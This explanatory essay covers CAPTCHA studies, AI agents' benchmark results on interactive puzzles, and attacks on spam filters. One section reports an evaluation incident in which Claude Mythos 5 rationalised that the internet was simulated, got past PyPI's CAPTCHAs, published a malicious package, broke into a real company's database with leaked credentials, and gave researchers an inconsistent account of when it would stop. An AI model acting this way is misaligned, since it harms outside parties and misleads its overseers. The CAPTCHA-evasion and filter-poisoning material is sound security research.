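The 100% is the share of whole sessions in which the program was accepted. In each session, Google's system sets one grid after another until it accepts the visitor. Sivakorn's 70.78% was the share of single challenges solved. A program with that solve rate and three independent tries would pass at least once 97.5% of the time, so the two results are much closer than they look.

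The program also ran only on Google's demonstration page, with 50 to 100 sessions for each arrangement. A program with a true failure rate of about 3% could still succeed in a hundred sessions out of a hundred. The program succeeded every time when its network address changed for each session. When all its sessions came from the same address, it passed for about 20 sessions and then faced nearly 200 challenges in a row without getting through.

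The number of grids per session is more informative, because it shows what Google's system was reacting to:

| Arrangement, with changing addresses | Average challenges per session | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 19.2 | 13 |
| Program with more human-looking pointer movement | 8.4 | 5 |
| The same, with a real user's cookies and browsing history | 2.7 | 2 |
| A person, with the same cookies and history | 3.5 | 2 |

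The recognizer identified buses equally well in all three of the program's arrangements, but the average fell sevenfold. Adding a real person's browsing data alone cut it by a factor of three. So by 2024, a visitor's record mattered at least as much as the answers to the puzzle.

Plesner and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the program and the person (p = 0.11). This doesn't establish that the two are equal, and the comparison seems to have involved only one human, who mostly got a different kind of grid, in which new pictures replace the ones already clicked. The result does show that a bot with a borrowed history can pass without standing out. Getting thousands of convincing histories would be harder, and Plesner and colleagues warned that heavy use of one set of cookies might lead to a block.

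### People against published bots

A single volunteer can't tell us how people in general cope with these tests. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, began by visiting the 200 most popular websites. They found reCAPTCHA on 68 of them, sliding puzzles and distorted text on 14 each, and small games on 9. They then paid people to solve ten types of test and compared the results with the best attacks in earlier papers. Leaving aside distorted text, the figures were:

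| Test | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Programs: seconds | Programs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA image grid | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha image grid | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 | no data | 5.3 | 96% |
| Arkose games | 18–42 | no data | no data | no data |

The checkbox row is probably wrong, since it is hard to see how 15% to 29% of people could fail to tick a box. The same paper reports that 85% of participants on the easy setting and 71% on the hard setting saw only a checkbox, so the row's figures are most likely how often Google asked for nothing more.

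In the other rows, people and programs did not face the same challenges. The program figures come from different papers and years, and providers change their puzzles, as Google did after 2016. The times for reCAPTCHA's grid are also partly a guess. Google didn't disclose who had seen a grid, so the researchers assigned the slowest times to it. Given these problems, a four-point difference in accuracy on that grid means very little. The hCaptcha difference is larger and harder to attribute to them.

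Searles and Tsudik concluded that image, text, game, slider and behavioral CAPTCHAs can no longer distinguish people from bots. Their table doesn't support this for games, because it has no result for bots on the Arkose puzzles. The conclusion seems right for image grids if it means that a capable attacker can match a typical user.

The burden on people is better established, and the study probably understates it. Participants who solved CAPTCHAs while filling in account forms took 26.7% longer on average than those who only solved CAPTCHAs. In a follow-up, 174 of 574 people quit before the end, although they were being paid. Those in the account-creation version were more than twice as likely to quit. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a 13-month study of more than 3,600 people using reCAPTCHA v2 on a real website, recommended retiring the technology.

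### A score in place of a puzzle

Google had already built a version without puzzles. Liu (2018) explained in *Introducing reCAPTCHA v3* that it would return a score and let the website decide what to do. Such a risk score uses behavior, device and network data to estimate how likely a visitor is to be a bot. It runs from 0.0 to 1.0, according to TechRadar's *Google is making CAPTCHA less annoying*. Low scores are suspicious. High Tech Forum's *reCAPTCHA* quotes a suggested default threshold of 0.5. A website might let high scorers in at once and ask the rest for an email confirmation, or turn them away.

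Google advised websites to put reCAPTCHA v3 on many pages and to label the main steps that visitors take, because attackers are easier to spot from their activity across a whole site than from one click on a login page.

The original CAPTCHA tested whether a visitor could do a task that was hard for machines, but v3's decision depends on what the operator knows about the visitor. The operator therefore needs an advantage in information, which may last longer because better image recognition doesn't help a bot whose browser has no history. But Sivakorn had already used cookies to show that attackers can manufacture a history if the system accepts one that takes little effort to create. Verdict, a business technology publication, reports that in 2019 a team beat v3's risk analysis with 97% accuracy, using a program that learned by trial and error.

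The method itself creates a privacy risk. In a 2019 Fast Company article, *Google's new reCAPTCHA has a dark side*, Schwab warned that Google might receive data about every page with v3 that a logged-in user opened, while only a small logo in the corner showed that v3 was running. According to Verdict, Google says it doesn't use the data for targeted advertising. High Tech Forum replied to Schwab that most of these websites already carry Google's advertising and analytics trackers, so v3 gives Google little new information. v3 may add little data, but unlike an advertising tracker, it can affect whether someone can open an account. Visitors who block trackers to protect their privacy now risk looking like bots.

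Knibbs, an IT company, describes research in which reCAPTCHA v3 gave low-risk scores to visitors who were logged in to Google. The people most likely to score badly are those Google knows least about, such as users of Tor, a network that hides where a visitor is connecting from. PerimeterX, a company that sells competing software, wrote in Digital Commerce 360 that at least 52.3% of the Tor traffic it saw showed no automated behavior. The company had an interest in saying so, and a bot that imitates people well would also show no automated behavior. But even if the true figure were much lower, websites that treated Tor as a sign of a bot would mistake many people for bots.

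These errors are also harder to correct. A visitor who misses a bus in a picture knows there was a test and can try another, but one with a low score may see only a failed payment or a form that won't submit, and can't tell which cookie or browser setting caused the problem. Searles and Tsudik object that the workings of behavioral tests are secret. Google has a reason for the secrecy, since publishing a list of suspicious signs would help attackers avoid them, but it also leaves innocent visitors without the information they would need to appeal.

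### Why websites might keep the puzzle

Defenders of v2 can reasonably say that no study has shown it to be useless against ordinary bots. Plesner and colleagues needed a trained recognizer, changing IP addresses and a real person's browsing data to match a human, and a crude script has none of these. Each puzzle also takes an attacker time or money, which matters when a fake account is worth only a fraction of a cent.

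Much of this protection, however, comes from the checks around the puzzle. Google shut out the program after 20 sessions because it had come back too often from one address, though it could still recognize pictures as well as before. A website can limit repeated visits without using an image puzzle. Sivakorn and colleagues add that such limits don't stop attackers who control many computers. Every honest visitor who gets a grid spends 15 to 26 seconds on it, while a bot's owner can run many sessions at once without attending to them.

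The better argument for the puzzle is that it gives people with bad scores a second chance, although passing it is weak evidence of being human because a good program can pass too. Plesner and colleagues note that websites using v3 often fall back on v2 for visitors whom the score would otherwise lock out. Newer systems such as Cloudflare's Turnstile also do without picture puzzles, and if a website offers no other way to appeal, a person it mistakes for a bot cannot show otherwise.

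## Interactive puzzles against AI agents, 2025 and 2026

Golle's program for cats and dogs and Plesner and colleagues' program for street scenes each learned from thousands of labeled pictures, and neither could have attempted the other's test. General AI models such as GPT-5 or Claude can attempt both because they take a picture and a written instruction together. An attacker can give one of them a puzzle with its instructions and get an answer, even if nobody trained the model on that kind of puzzle. The answer may well be wrong, but the attacker no longer has to collect thousands of new examples when a website changes its puzzle.

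Developers have also connected these models to web browsers to create AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click, drag and type. Agents encounter CAPTCHAs even during harmless tasks, such as shopping for their users. Until 2025 there was little evidence of how well agents handled them, because researchers who built tests for browsing agents usually left out pages with CAPTCHAs.

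### Dragging, ordering and keeping track

*Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, May 2025) tested AI agents on 225 puzzles of 20 types. It left out distorted text and simple image classification, which ordinary recognition programs can already solve. Each puzzle took several actions, such as dragging a jigsaw piece into place, lining up a slider, or clicking icons in a given order. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles. The best of nine agents, which ran on OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40.0%. The next best, on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 25% each, and the one on GPT-4o solved 5.7%.

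Each agent attempted each type of puzzle only once, so 40% probably means 8 out of 20, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 61%. Even 61% is far below the human score, but a test that programs pass 22% of the time is broken under both numerical thresholds for text CAPTCHAs. The price of an attempt was therefore the main protection for these puzzles in 2025. Luo and colleagues list a cost of $66.40 for the o3 agent. Each success cost about 74 cents if that sum covered all 225 puzzles, or over $8 if it covered only 20, compared with the 0.1 or 0.2 cents that a solving service charges.

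Some of the difficulty comes from the number of steps. Luo and colleagues asked people to describe how they solved each puzzle and counted an average of 2.94 acts of looking, planning and moving. As with Asirra's twelve photographs, the chance of a mistake grows with each step. If a puzzle had three equally hard steps, an agent that got each one right 74% of the time would pass about 40% of the time, while a person who got each one right 98% of the time would pass 94% of the time.

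Asirra was still broken within about a year, so the number of steps can't be the whole explanation. Interactive puzzles also require precision. A program can answer a photo grid by identifying which squares contain a bus, but to align a slider it has to stop within a few pixels of the right place. In many of these puzzles, the picture also changes as the solver works. A wrong move in a tile puzzle, unlike a wrong choice in a photo grid, changes the picture that the agent has to reason about next. The agent must notice the change, remember what it has already done, and recognize when it has finished.

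### Knowing the answer but missing the spot

An agent might fail a slider puzzle because it can't see where the gap is or because it controls the pointer badly. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) removed pointer control from the experiment by giving each model the picture and the instruction and asking for a short written answer, such as a tile number or a pair of coordinates. The experiment used 378 puzzles of 18 types from a larger version of the same collection, and seven models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1 in two settings, Claude Sonnet 4.5, two versions of Gemini 2.5, and the open model Qwen-3-VL.

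On the first try, with only the website's own instruction, the models were right 42.3% of the time on average. Carefully rewritten instructions raised this to just 43.4%. The best model, GPT-5, reached 60.7%. These averages hide a sharp split between types of puzzle:

- Eleven types had average scores above 40%. They included picking out an animal, matching objects, and following a path through a picture.
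- One type, clicking on a particular geometric shape, came out at around 30%.
- Six types stayed below 20%: clicking icons in order, placing a dot at the end of a winding path, pointing to the largest of several areas, adding up dice, selecting the patches of a picture that contain an object, and rotating an object to match another.

The models' written explanations show what went wrong in the last group. In one dice puzzle, GPT-5 correctly explained that only the top faces count, gave a subtotal for each of the six panels, and added the subtotals correctly to get 92. The right answer was 69, so it must have misread the dice. In another puzzle, GPT-5 described tracing a green path from a toy car to the path's far end, then gave coordinates more than 700 pixels from the target. It usually worked out the right order for clicking icons, but some of its clicks missed them by 40 to 300 pixels.

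Adding two solved examples to the prompt raised GPT-5's score from 0% to 50% on rotation and from 10% to 25% on clicking in order, but it still scored zero on the other four hard types. The zero on patch puzzles is weak evidence of how hard the patches are to see, because in all four of the puzzles that Wang and colleagues examined closely, GPT-5 had mistakenly described the picture from a solved example (a street festival at night) instead of the one it was supposed to search.

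Wang and colleagues call a type "broken" when the average score is above 40%, a threshold forty times higher than the 1% used by Bursztein and colleagues. By their own formula, a solver that is right 10% of the time and gets three independent tries succeeds 27% of the time. A few scores of zero don't show that a type is safe by the 1% rule, because the collection holds only about 21 puzzles of each type on average. A solver with a true success rate of 13% would fail all 21 about one time in twenty. To rule out a success rate of 1% with the same confidence, researchers would need about 300 failures in a row.

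AI agents solved the easier types in tens of seconds, so delay was no longer much of an obstacle. The hired workers in Motoyama and colleagues' study took a median of 14 seconds. Cost may still have been a problem. Wang and colleagues describe the agents' cost as human-like, because each success on the easier types cost less than 10 cents and they put human labor at 0.5 to 2 cents per puzzle. But solving services usually charge much less than that labor estimate, and 10 cents is at least fifty times their price. Unless the agents' actual cost was far below 10 cents, a spammer in 2025 still had good reason to hire people. The hard types cost ten to a hundred times more per success than the easier ones.

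An attacker's program could also learn from its failures. In a revised version of the paper, Wang and colleagues let the models keep their earlier reasoning and answers during a session and told them only whether each attempt had passed. They present the results as further support for the division between easy and hard types.

The researchers also redesigned one of the easy puzzles, in which the visitor picks out an animal, so that it required counting and a precise location. The strongest models' success rate fell from over 95% to 0%, confirming that the researchers had identified a real weakness. As with distorted text, the puzzle's value to a website also depends on how many human visitors it turns away.

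### Checking how the answer came about

By June 2026 the best agents had improved a great deal at the same kinds of task. Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL* (short for "Humanity's Last Line of Verification"), tested eight models on ten families of puzzle, working through a simulated browser. Here are the results for the three strongest:

| Condition | Families | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
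|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean page | 10 | 90.0% | 73.8% | 70.0% |
| Cluttered page, some with decoy buttons | 10 | 79.2% | 65.8% | 70.4% |
| Five families, normal difficulty | 5 | 97.8% | 73.7% | 79.2% |
| The same five, hard variants | 5 | 62.0% | 24.0% | 37.0% |
| Eight families, answer checked | 8 | 88.0% | 71.3% | 65.8% |
| The same eight, answer and actions checked | 8 | 23.8% | 45.0% | 26.3% |

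(The row for five families at normal difficulty averages the scores that Song and colleagues give for each family.)

Four of the eight models transcribed distorted text perfectly. Clicking icons in order was the hardest task, and it had also been among the hardest for Wang and colleagues' models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 55.5% on it, and the average model scored 21%.

The hard variants exist for only five puzzle families, all of which had been easy for Claude Opus 4.6. On those five, its score fell from 97.8% to 62.0%, a larger drop than a comparison with its overall score of 90.0% would suggest. Some of the changes were small. In the tile puzzle, in which the solver restores a scrambled picture, the hard version had two swapped pairs of tiles instead of one, and the model's score fell from 96.5% to 40%.

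The biggest drop came from trace checking. A trace is the record of what the solver did on the page, including where it clicked and how it dragged. Under trace checking, an attempt passes only if the final answer is right and the trace is a believable way of reaching it. Song and colleagues used four main kinds of check:

- For sliders and jigsaws, the trace must show a continuous drag, with a start, an end, enough movement, and no sudden jumps.
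- When the solver has to click several targets, the clicks must not all land at suspiciously similar distances from the targets' centers.
- In selection puzzles, the solver must not keep repeating the same wrong choice.
- In tile and board puzzles, every move must be one that the rules allow.

With these checks, Claude Opus 4.6's score on eight puzzle families fell from 88.0% to 23.8%. If it found the right answers as often as before, about 27% of them came with an acceptable trace. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been well behind, led with 45.0%.

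This defense may be weaker than it looks. On the tile puzzle, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 96.5% to zero, while Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed (53.75% to 49.75%). Claude's complete failure seems more likely to come from a fixed habit in how it moves tiles than from an inability to solve the puzzle. An attacker could probably change that habit in the software that controls the pointer, without a better model, much as Plesner and colleagues changed their program's pointer movement.

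Song and colleagues' figures are also quite noisy. GPT-5.4 did better on the tile puzzle with trace checking (50.25%) than without it (36.5%). An extra condition can't make a puzzle easier to pass, so the two rates must come from different samples, and gaps of ten or fifteen points on a single puzzle family may mean little. The fall from 88.0% to 23.8% is much too large to dismiss as noise.

Song and colleagues give no human pass rate for any of these conditions. The omission matters most for trace checking, because people who use a keyboard or an assistive device may also not produce an ordinary drag. Without human pass rates, nobody can say whether the checks widened the gap between people and programs or just made the test stricter for both.

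The benchmark also leaves out the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.1, so its scores probably understate how well the models available to attackers by that autumn could perform.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the software registry

In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which its models had gained access to real systems during security evaluations. One incident involved a long struggle with CAPTCHAs. An outside partner had built an exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a secret. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

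The model reached the internet within about 30 actions. It had read in the exercise's documents that an employee of the fictional company regularly installed a Python package whose name nobody had yet registered on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the employee to install it, which required a PyPI account.

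The model immediately noticed the bot protection on PyPI's registration page and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet." One action later, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack on the real world and not okay, but then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. Anthropic's researchers later replayed the run from this point and asked the model why it was continuing. It replied that it would stop if it met genuine-looking identity checks. But in the original run, when email providers asked for a phone number, it looked for cryptocurrency to buy one.

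TechRadar's *Anthropic reveals rogue AI agents hate CAPTCHAs, just like you* reports that the model failed to type five characters correctly, failed a puzzle with crocodiles, and was then given one with frogs. Infobae's *Anthropic revela el punto débil de sus agentes de IA rebeldes* (2026) adds that it went over the same pictures repeatedly, lost track of a puzzle that had opened in a new window, took so long over one puzzle that it expired, and failed a slider puzzle.

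According to Inc. Russia, the model also failed some attempts because it was too slow. The short-lived token for a solved puzzle kept expiring before the model submitted the registration form, so the website appeared to reject correct answers for no reason. The model succeeded once it worked faster. Benchmarks can easily miss this problem. Song and colleagues, for example, allowed 20 minutes for each puzzle.

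The model found a free disposable email provider that PyPI had not blocked, registered, and published three versions of its package. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them. One leaked its access credentials, which the model used to get into that company's live database. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour. (Anthropic at first said about 90 minutes and corrected the figure on September 10.)

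### How much of the transcript went on CAPTCHAs

Anthropic also published the 1,022-page transcript of the run. Press reports disagree about how much of it concerns CAPTCHAs. Inc. Russia counts about 150 pages, or 15%, while Infobae reports "hundreds" of pages and quotes the data scientist Colin Fraser, who put the share at about 95%.

According to Anthropic's timeline, the run lasted 1,881 actions, and the model began publishing at around action 1,395. Roughly a quarter of the run came after registration, when the model was using stolen credentials or preparing a second package. Unless those later actions take up very few pages, 95% can't be right, and Fraser was probably exaggerating for effect. The model took about 1,300 actions, or 70% of the run, to get from deciding to publish to its first upload, but it used many of them to find an email address and a phone number. So 150 pages may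 be a fair count of the puzzles alone, and "hundreds" may include other parts of the registration. Either way, CAPTCHAs took up a large part of the run, and Fraser's comparison with the attack code is more accurate than his percentage, because the model had much less trouble writing the malicious package than getting an account.

### Delayed but not stopped

Claude Mythos 5 is capable enough that Anthropic restricts access to it, yet puzzles meant for ordinary visitors delayed it for hours. Defenders of CAPTCHAs can take encouragement from this, because CAPTCHAs were invented to stop attackers who want thousands of accounts, and those attackers can't spend hours of a frontier model's time on each one.

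But the model got the one account it needed. To someone who wants to plant malicious software in a public registry, a single success is worth far more than the extra effort a CAPTCHA requires. The delay would also have been more useful if somebody had been watching. The run took place in April, and Anthropic found it only when it later searched about 141,000 transcripts.

The episode may make the CAPTCHA look stronger than it was, because the model was working alone and had no money. Most websites don't have to worry about that kind of attacker. A criminal with the same model and a few dollars could have paid a service to solve the CAPTCHA.

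It is also unclear how long even that protection will last. In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, Schneier (2026) discussed the incident alongside unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game made of increasingly absurd CAPTCHAs. "It's hard to know what to believe right now," he wrote. Nobody has confirmed the reports, and the game isn't a deployed defense. The game is also hard for people. One of Schneier's readers, despite years of working in biology, got stuck on level 4, which asks the player to pick out the vegetables.

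## Email spam filters: early rules failed, learned filters kept pace

An email provider can't easily give a CAPTCHA to everyone who writes to its customers, so it runs a spam filter, a program that examines each incoming message and estimates whether the recipient would want it. Early filters failed for much the same reason as distorted-text CAPTCHAs. Later filters, which learn from examples, have faced equally persistent attackers and still keep most spam out of most inboxes.

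### Keyword rules and blocklists

According to MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003), early spam filters looked for words such as "Viagra", "FREE Offer" and "unsubscribe", and spammers soon wrote "V1agra", "FREEE Offer" and "un$ubscribe" instead. People could still read these spellings, but a program that looked for exact words could not. Yahoo likewise used distorted words to keep out spammers' programs.

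Stricter rules also block more real mail. The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing such rules. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), he reports that filtering on the word "click" alone would have caught 79.7% of the spam he had collected, with 1.2% false positives. The last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and he lost more legitimate messages each time he tightened the rules.

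Other early defenses checked the sender instead of the text. A blocklist is a shared list of network addresses that have sent spam, and a mail server can refuse mail from them. A spammer can get around it by sending from another address, such as that of a hijacked mail server. Botnets, networks of infected computers controlled by one owner, later made this very cheap. Around 2011, infected computers cost about $200 per thousand in Western countries and $5 to $10 per thousand in Asia, so losing one to a blocklist cost a spammer about 20 cents at most.

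Blocklists were a partial defense. In the spring of 2008, researchers infiltrated a large botnet called Storm and watched more than 40,000 of its machines report on their deliveries. About 81% of these machines appeared on one widely used blocklist, most of them before the researchers saw them receive any spam to send. Many mail servers accepted less mail from a machine after it was listed. But Storm had plenty of other machines, and some mail servers apparently didn't use the list.

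### Learning from sorted mail

In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) had a program learn which words distinguish junk from legitimate mail, using messages that people had already sorted. The program measured how often each word appeared in each group and used those frequencies to estimate the probability that a new message was junk.

They also gave it about 35 suspicious phrases and 20 clues that had nothing to do with the wording. Junk mail almost never came from university addresses, for example, and it usually arrived at night without attachments. These clues made a large difference. On 251 test messages, the program misfiled 6.6% of the legitimate mail when it used words alone, and none when it used everything. (The percentages imply 76 legitimate messages in the test, so a true error rate of almost 4% could easily have produced no errors.)

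The program called a message junk only if it estimated the probability of junk at more than 99.9%. This threshold is right for someone who would rather see 999 junk messages than lose one real message. In a week-long trial on one user's mail, the program caught 36 of 45 junk messages and misfiled 3 of 177 legitimate ones. Two of the three were news stories about "hype" among search engines, and the third was spam that somebody had forwarded with the comment "Check out this spam".

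Graham had the same idea four years later, and his essay made it popular. The essay cited no earlier research, and in *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003) he wrote that indignant readers then sent him the references.

His filter gives each word a spam probability:

p = b / (b + 2g)

Here b is the number of times the word occurs in the user's spam, divided by the number of spam messages, and g is the same figure for legitimate mail. Suppose the user has 4,000 messages of each kind, and a word occurs 200 times in the spam and 5 times in the legitimate mail. Then b is 0.05, g is 0.00125, and p is about 0.95. Graham doubled g to reduce false positives and kept every p between 0.01 and 0.99 so that no single word could determine the result.

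For a new message, the filter takes the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) / [(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)]

The filter classifies a message as spam if P is above 0.9. For example, a short message might have three informative words with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.20. The product of these probabilities is 0.1881, and the product of their complements (0.01, 0.05 and 0.80) is 0.0004, so P is 0.1881 / (0.1881 + 0.0004), or about 0.998.

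The calculation is easier to follow as odds. A word at 0.99 multiplies the odds of spam by 99, one at 0.95 multiplies them by 19, and one at 0.20 divides them by 4. Together, the three words give odds of about 470 to 1 that the message is spam.

The formula treats each word as independent evidence, but some words, such as "special" and "offer", often appear together. Counting them as separate clues overstates the evidence. This is one reason why, as Graham noticed, few messages get probabilities in the middle of the range. The filter can still sort messages well even if its percentages are too extreme.

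Respelling a word no longer gets spam past the filter for long. A word new to the filter gets a spam probability of 0.4, which counts slightly toward the message being legitimate. But once "V1agra" has appeared five times in a user's spam and never in their legitimate mail, its probability is 0.99. The odd spelling is then better evidence of spam than the correct one, because a friend or a pharmacist might write "Viagra" but probably wouldn't write "V1agra".

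Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and produced no false positives. He acknowledged that he had trained and tested it only on his own mail, and argued that everyone's filter should be trained on their own mail.

### Adding innocent words

Under the same formula, a spammer can get past the filter by adding words with a low spam probability. If the spammer adds three words with a probability of 0.05 to the short message above, each one divides the odds by 19. The odds fall from 470 to 1 to about 1 to 15, and P falls to about 0.06. Two such words would have been enough to bring P below Graham's threshold of 0.9. The recipient still sees the advertisement and can ignore the extra words.

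Graham's own filter was harder to get past than this example suggests. A typical spam had more than fifteen words at 0.99, so a word at 0.05 would not be extreme enough to count. The spammer would need words with the lowest scores, which differ from person to person. For Graham they included "perl", "python" and the surname of his friend Morris. One spam got through to him because it happened to be full of programming terms, which would have been neutral for most people.

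In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu wrote that spammers' tricks had not yet been very effective against statistical filters, and that the variety of filters in use made a single attack less likely to work everywhere.

A year later, Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how well such an attack could work. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled as spam or legitimate. One was a naive Bayes filter, the type Sahami and colleagues had used. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which sets all the word weights together to separate the two groups as well as possible. With both filters set to misfile 10% of legitimate mail (some of this apparent error came from users' mislabeling), the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam.

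They then estimated how many innocent words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through:

| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Common words (best of four lists) | 898 | 845 |
| Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam (best of four lists) | 112 | 149 |
| A few thousand test messages to the filter | 59 | 20 |
| Over 60,000 test messages to the filter | 29 | 9 |

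Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because spammers had already used so many of them. The better methods worked very well, and the last two worked best against the filter that was more accurate on ordinary mail. That filter relied heavily on a few informative words. The word that counted most toward legitimate mail had 63% of the weight needed to get a typical blocked spam through, compared with 13% for the strongest word in the naive Bayes filter.

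The only effective remedy Lowd and Meek found was to retrain the filter often. They took 5,000 new messages, added innocent words to the spam among them, and retrained the filters with those messages included. Before retraining, the attacks had cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% to 87% for naive Bayes and by over 99% for maximum entropy. Afterward, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack, or slightly more. Retraining worked because a word that appears in thousands of spam messages is no longer a sign that a message is innocent.

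The experiment tested recovery from an attack that the filter had already seen, so it doesn't show that a retrained filter would withstand a new list of words. Lowd and Meek assumed and hoped that defenders could retrain faster than spammers could find a new list.

Retraining also lets an attacker influence what the filter learns. If spam contains many common words, a filter trained on it treats those words as suspicious and blocks real mail. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reviews two tests of this. In one, the share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67%, and in the other from 94% to 84%. The proposed remedy was to treat as neutral any words an attacker could easily guess. In later experiments on SpamBayes, an open-source filter, attack messages making up 1% of the training set were enough to make the filter unusable.

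### Filtering as a game

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues asked whether a filter could be prepared for an attack in advance. They described the contest between filter and attacker as a game in which each side could gain or lose.

In the model, the spammer gains 20 points for every spam that gets through and loses 1 point for every word added, so adding more than 20 words isn't worthwhile. The filter gains 1 point for each message it sorts correctly and loses 1 for each spam it misses. It loses 10, 100 or 1,000 points for blocking a legitimate message, depending on the version of the model.

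The game starts with an ordinary naive Bayes filter. The spammer finds the changes that will get each message through with the least effort. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for these changes. For each innocent-looking message, it checks which more obvious spams a spammer could have turned into that message with acceptable effort. If such spams are common enough, it treats the message as disguised spam.

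An ordinary spam filter and one designed to expect disguised spam were tested on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 481 spams and 2,412 legitimate messages. With the mildest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, the ordinary filter missed 94 spams, but it missed all 481 when the spammer added words. The filter that expected this attack missed 93. It also blocked no legitimate mail, while the ordinary filter had blocked two messages, because a slightly suspicious message is less likely to be spam if spammers always disguise theirs.

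Replacing words with synonyms was harder to counter. The ordinary filter missed 408 of the altered spams and the prepared filter still missed 164.

These results assume that the spammer knows exactly how the ordinary filter works but doesn't suspect that the defender has replaced it, and that the defender knows what the spammer is willing to pay. Lowd and Meek thought these assumptions unrealistic. The experiment mainly shows how much the defender gains from guessing correctly about the attacker.

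Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for several rounds, with both sides adapting, and it never reached a stable outcome. Spammers used certain innocent words until the filter began to count them as evidence of spam, then switched to others. Once the filter treated the first words as innocent again, spammers went back to them. Still, in every round, the filter designed to anticipate attacks did much better than the one that wasn't.

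### Why filters could keep up

The experiments on retraining suggest that fresh labels were essential. People see the spam that reaches their inbox and can label it by pressing a button, whereas a website that admits a bot may never find out. *Some Plan(s) for Spam* shows the effect even for one person, whose learned filter was 95% accurate within a day of being installed, 97% within a week and almost 99% after two months.

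Personal filters may have mattered less than Graham expected. *Spam Filtering's Last Stand*, an early reply to his essay, argued that tailoring filters to each user would not keep the filters effective. Lowd and Meek trained one filter for everyone because each Hotmail user had labeled too few messages, and retraining still restored its accuracy. Many recent labels can apparently make up for the lack of personalization.

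Advances in machine learning also helped defenders, who could put a better text classifier straight into a spam filter. With CAPTCHAs, better programs for reading distorted letters mainly helped attackers, because websites still had to show something that people could read. But a more advanced spam filter was not necessarily harder to evade. Nine well-chosen words were enough to get half the blocked spam past Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter, the more advanced of the two they tested. Without retraining, it would have been a weaker defense than the simpler filter against a well-informed attacker.

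Spam filters differ from CAPTCHAs most clearly in that they require no skill from legitimate senders. When Google made its CAPTCHA letters harder to read, every visitor had to read them. Lowd and Meek's filters used almost 290,000 features, but people emailing Hotmail users didn't need to know about any of them. Defenders could therefore make filters much more complicated without making email harder to use. Filtering mistakes still harm people, who may not notice them, as with reCAPTCHA v3's hidden scores. Someone whose job application lands in a spam folder may just think the employer wasn't interested. Graham saw that this problem gets worse as filters improve, because people stop checking their spam folders.

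Filters also use evidence that a spammer can't change by rewriting the message. An early filter by Sahami and colleagues used clues about the sender, and Graham's filter learned the names of servers and mail programs from each message's technical headers. Graham guessed that spammers would find innocent-looking headers even harder to produce than innocent-looking text.

Email's original design let anyone put any address in the "From" line, so a filter could not rely on it. Three standards now address this:

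- With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain, such as example.com, publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them.
- With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server adds a cryptographic signature. The receiving server checks it against a key that the domain's owner has published.
- With DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance), the owner says what should happen to mail that fails these checks. DMARC also requires that the domain that passed SPF or DKIM match the one in the "From" line.

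Better writing software doesn't help anyone forge a DKIM signature, so this part of the defense doesn't depend on a capability gap. But authentication only establishes which domain sent a message. A spammer can register a new domain, set up all three standards correctly and send authenticated spam. In 2011, anyone could buy domains in bulk for less than $1 each. Authentication gives providers a reliable name to attach a reputation to, and a new domain has no good reputation to lose.

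Finally, a spam filter can miss some spam and still be useful. One that misses 1% is doing well, because each miss puts one unwanted message in front of one person, who will probably delete it. By contrast, a program that solves just 1% of a website's CAPTCHAs may be enough to break the test, because each success gives the attacker an account that can send many messages. Dalvi and colleagues' scoring for spam filters treats a missed spam as a minor error, deducting 1 point for it and up to 1,000 for a lost legitimate message.

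### Twelve million messages for one sale

The amount of spam that a filter can safely miss depends on how much spammers earn from the messages that get through. To measure those earnings, the researchers who infiltrated the Storm botnet in 2008 changed the links in some of its advertisements for an online pharmacy. Anyone who clicked arrived at a harmless copy of the shop, which recorded what they did but took no payment.

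Over 26 days, the researchers' servers relayed orders to the botnet's machines to send about 348 million of these advertisements. Mail servers accepted an estimated 83 million. The copied shop had 10,522 visits, and 28 visitors tried to buy something, or about one attempted purchase for every 12 million messages. In the researchers' test accounts, Gmail let about 7 in 100,000 messages into the inbox, Yahoo about 2, and Hotmail none.

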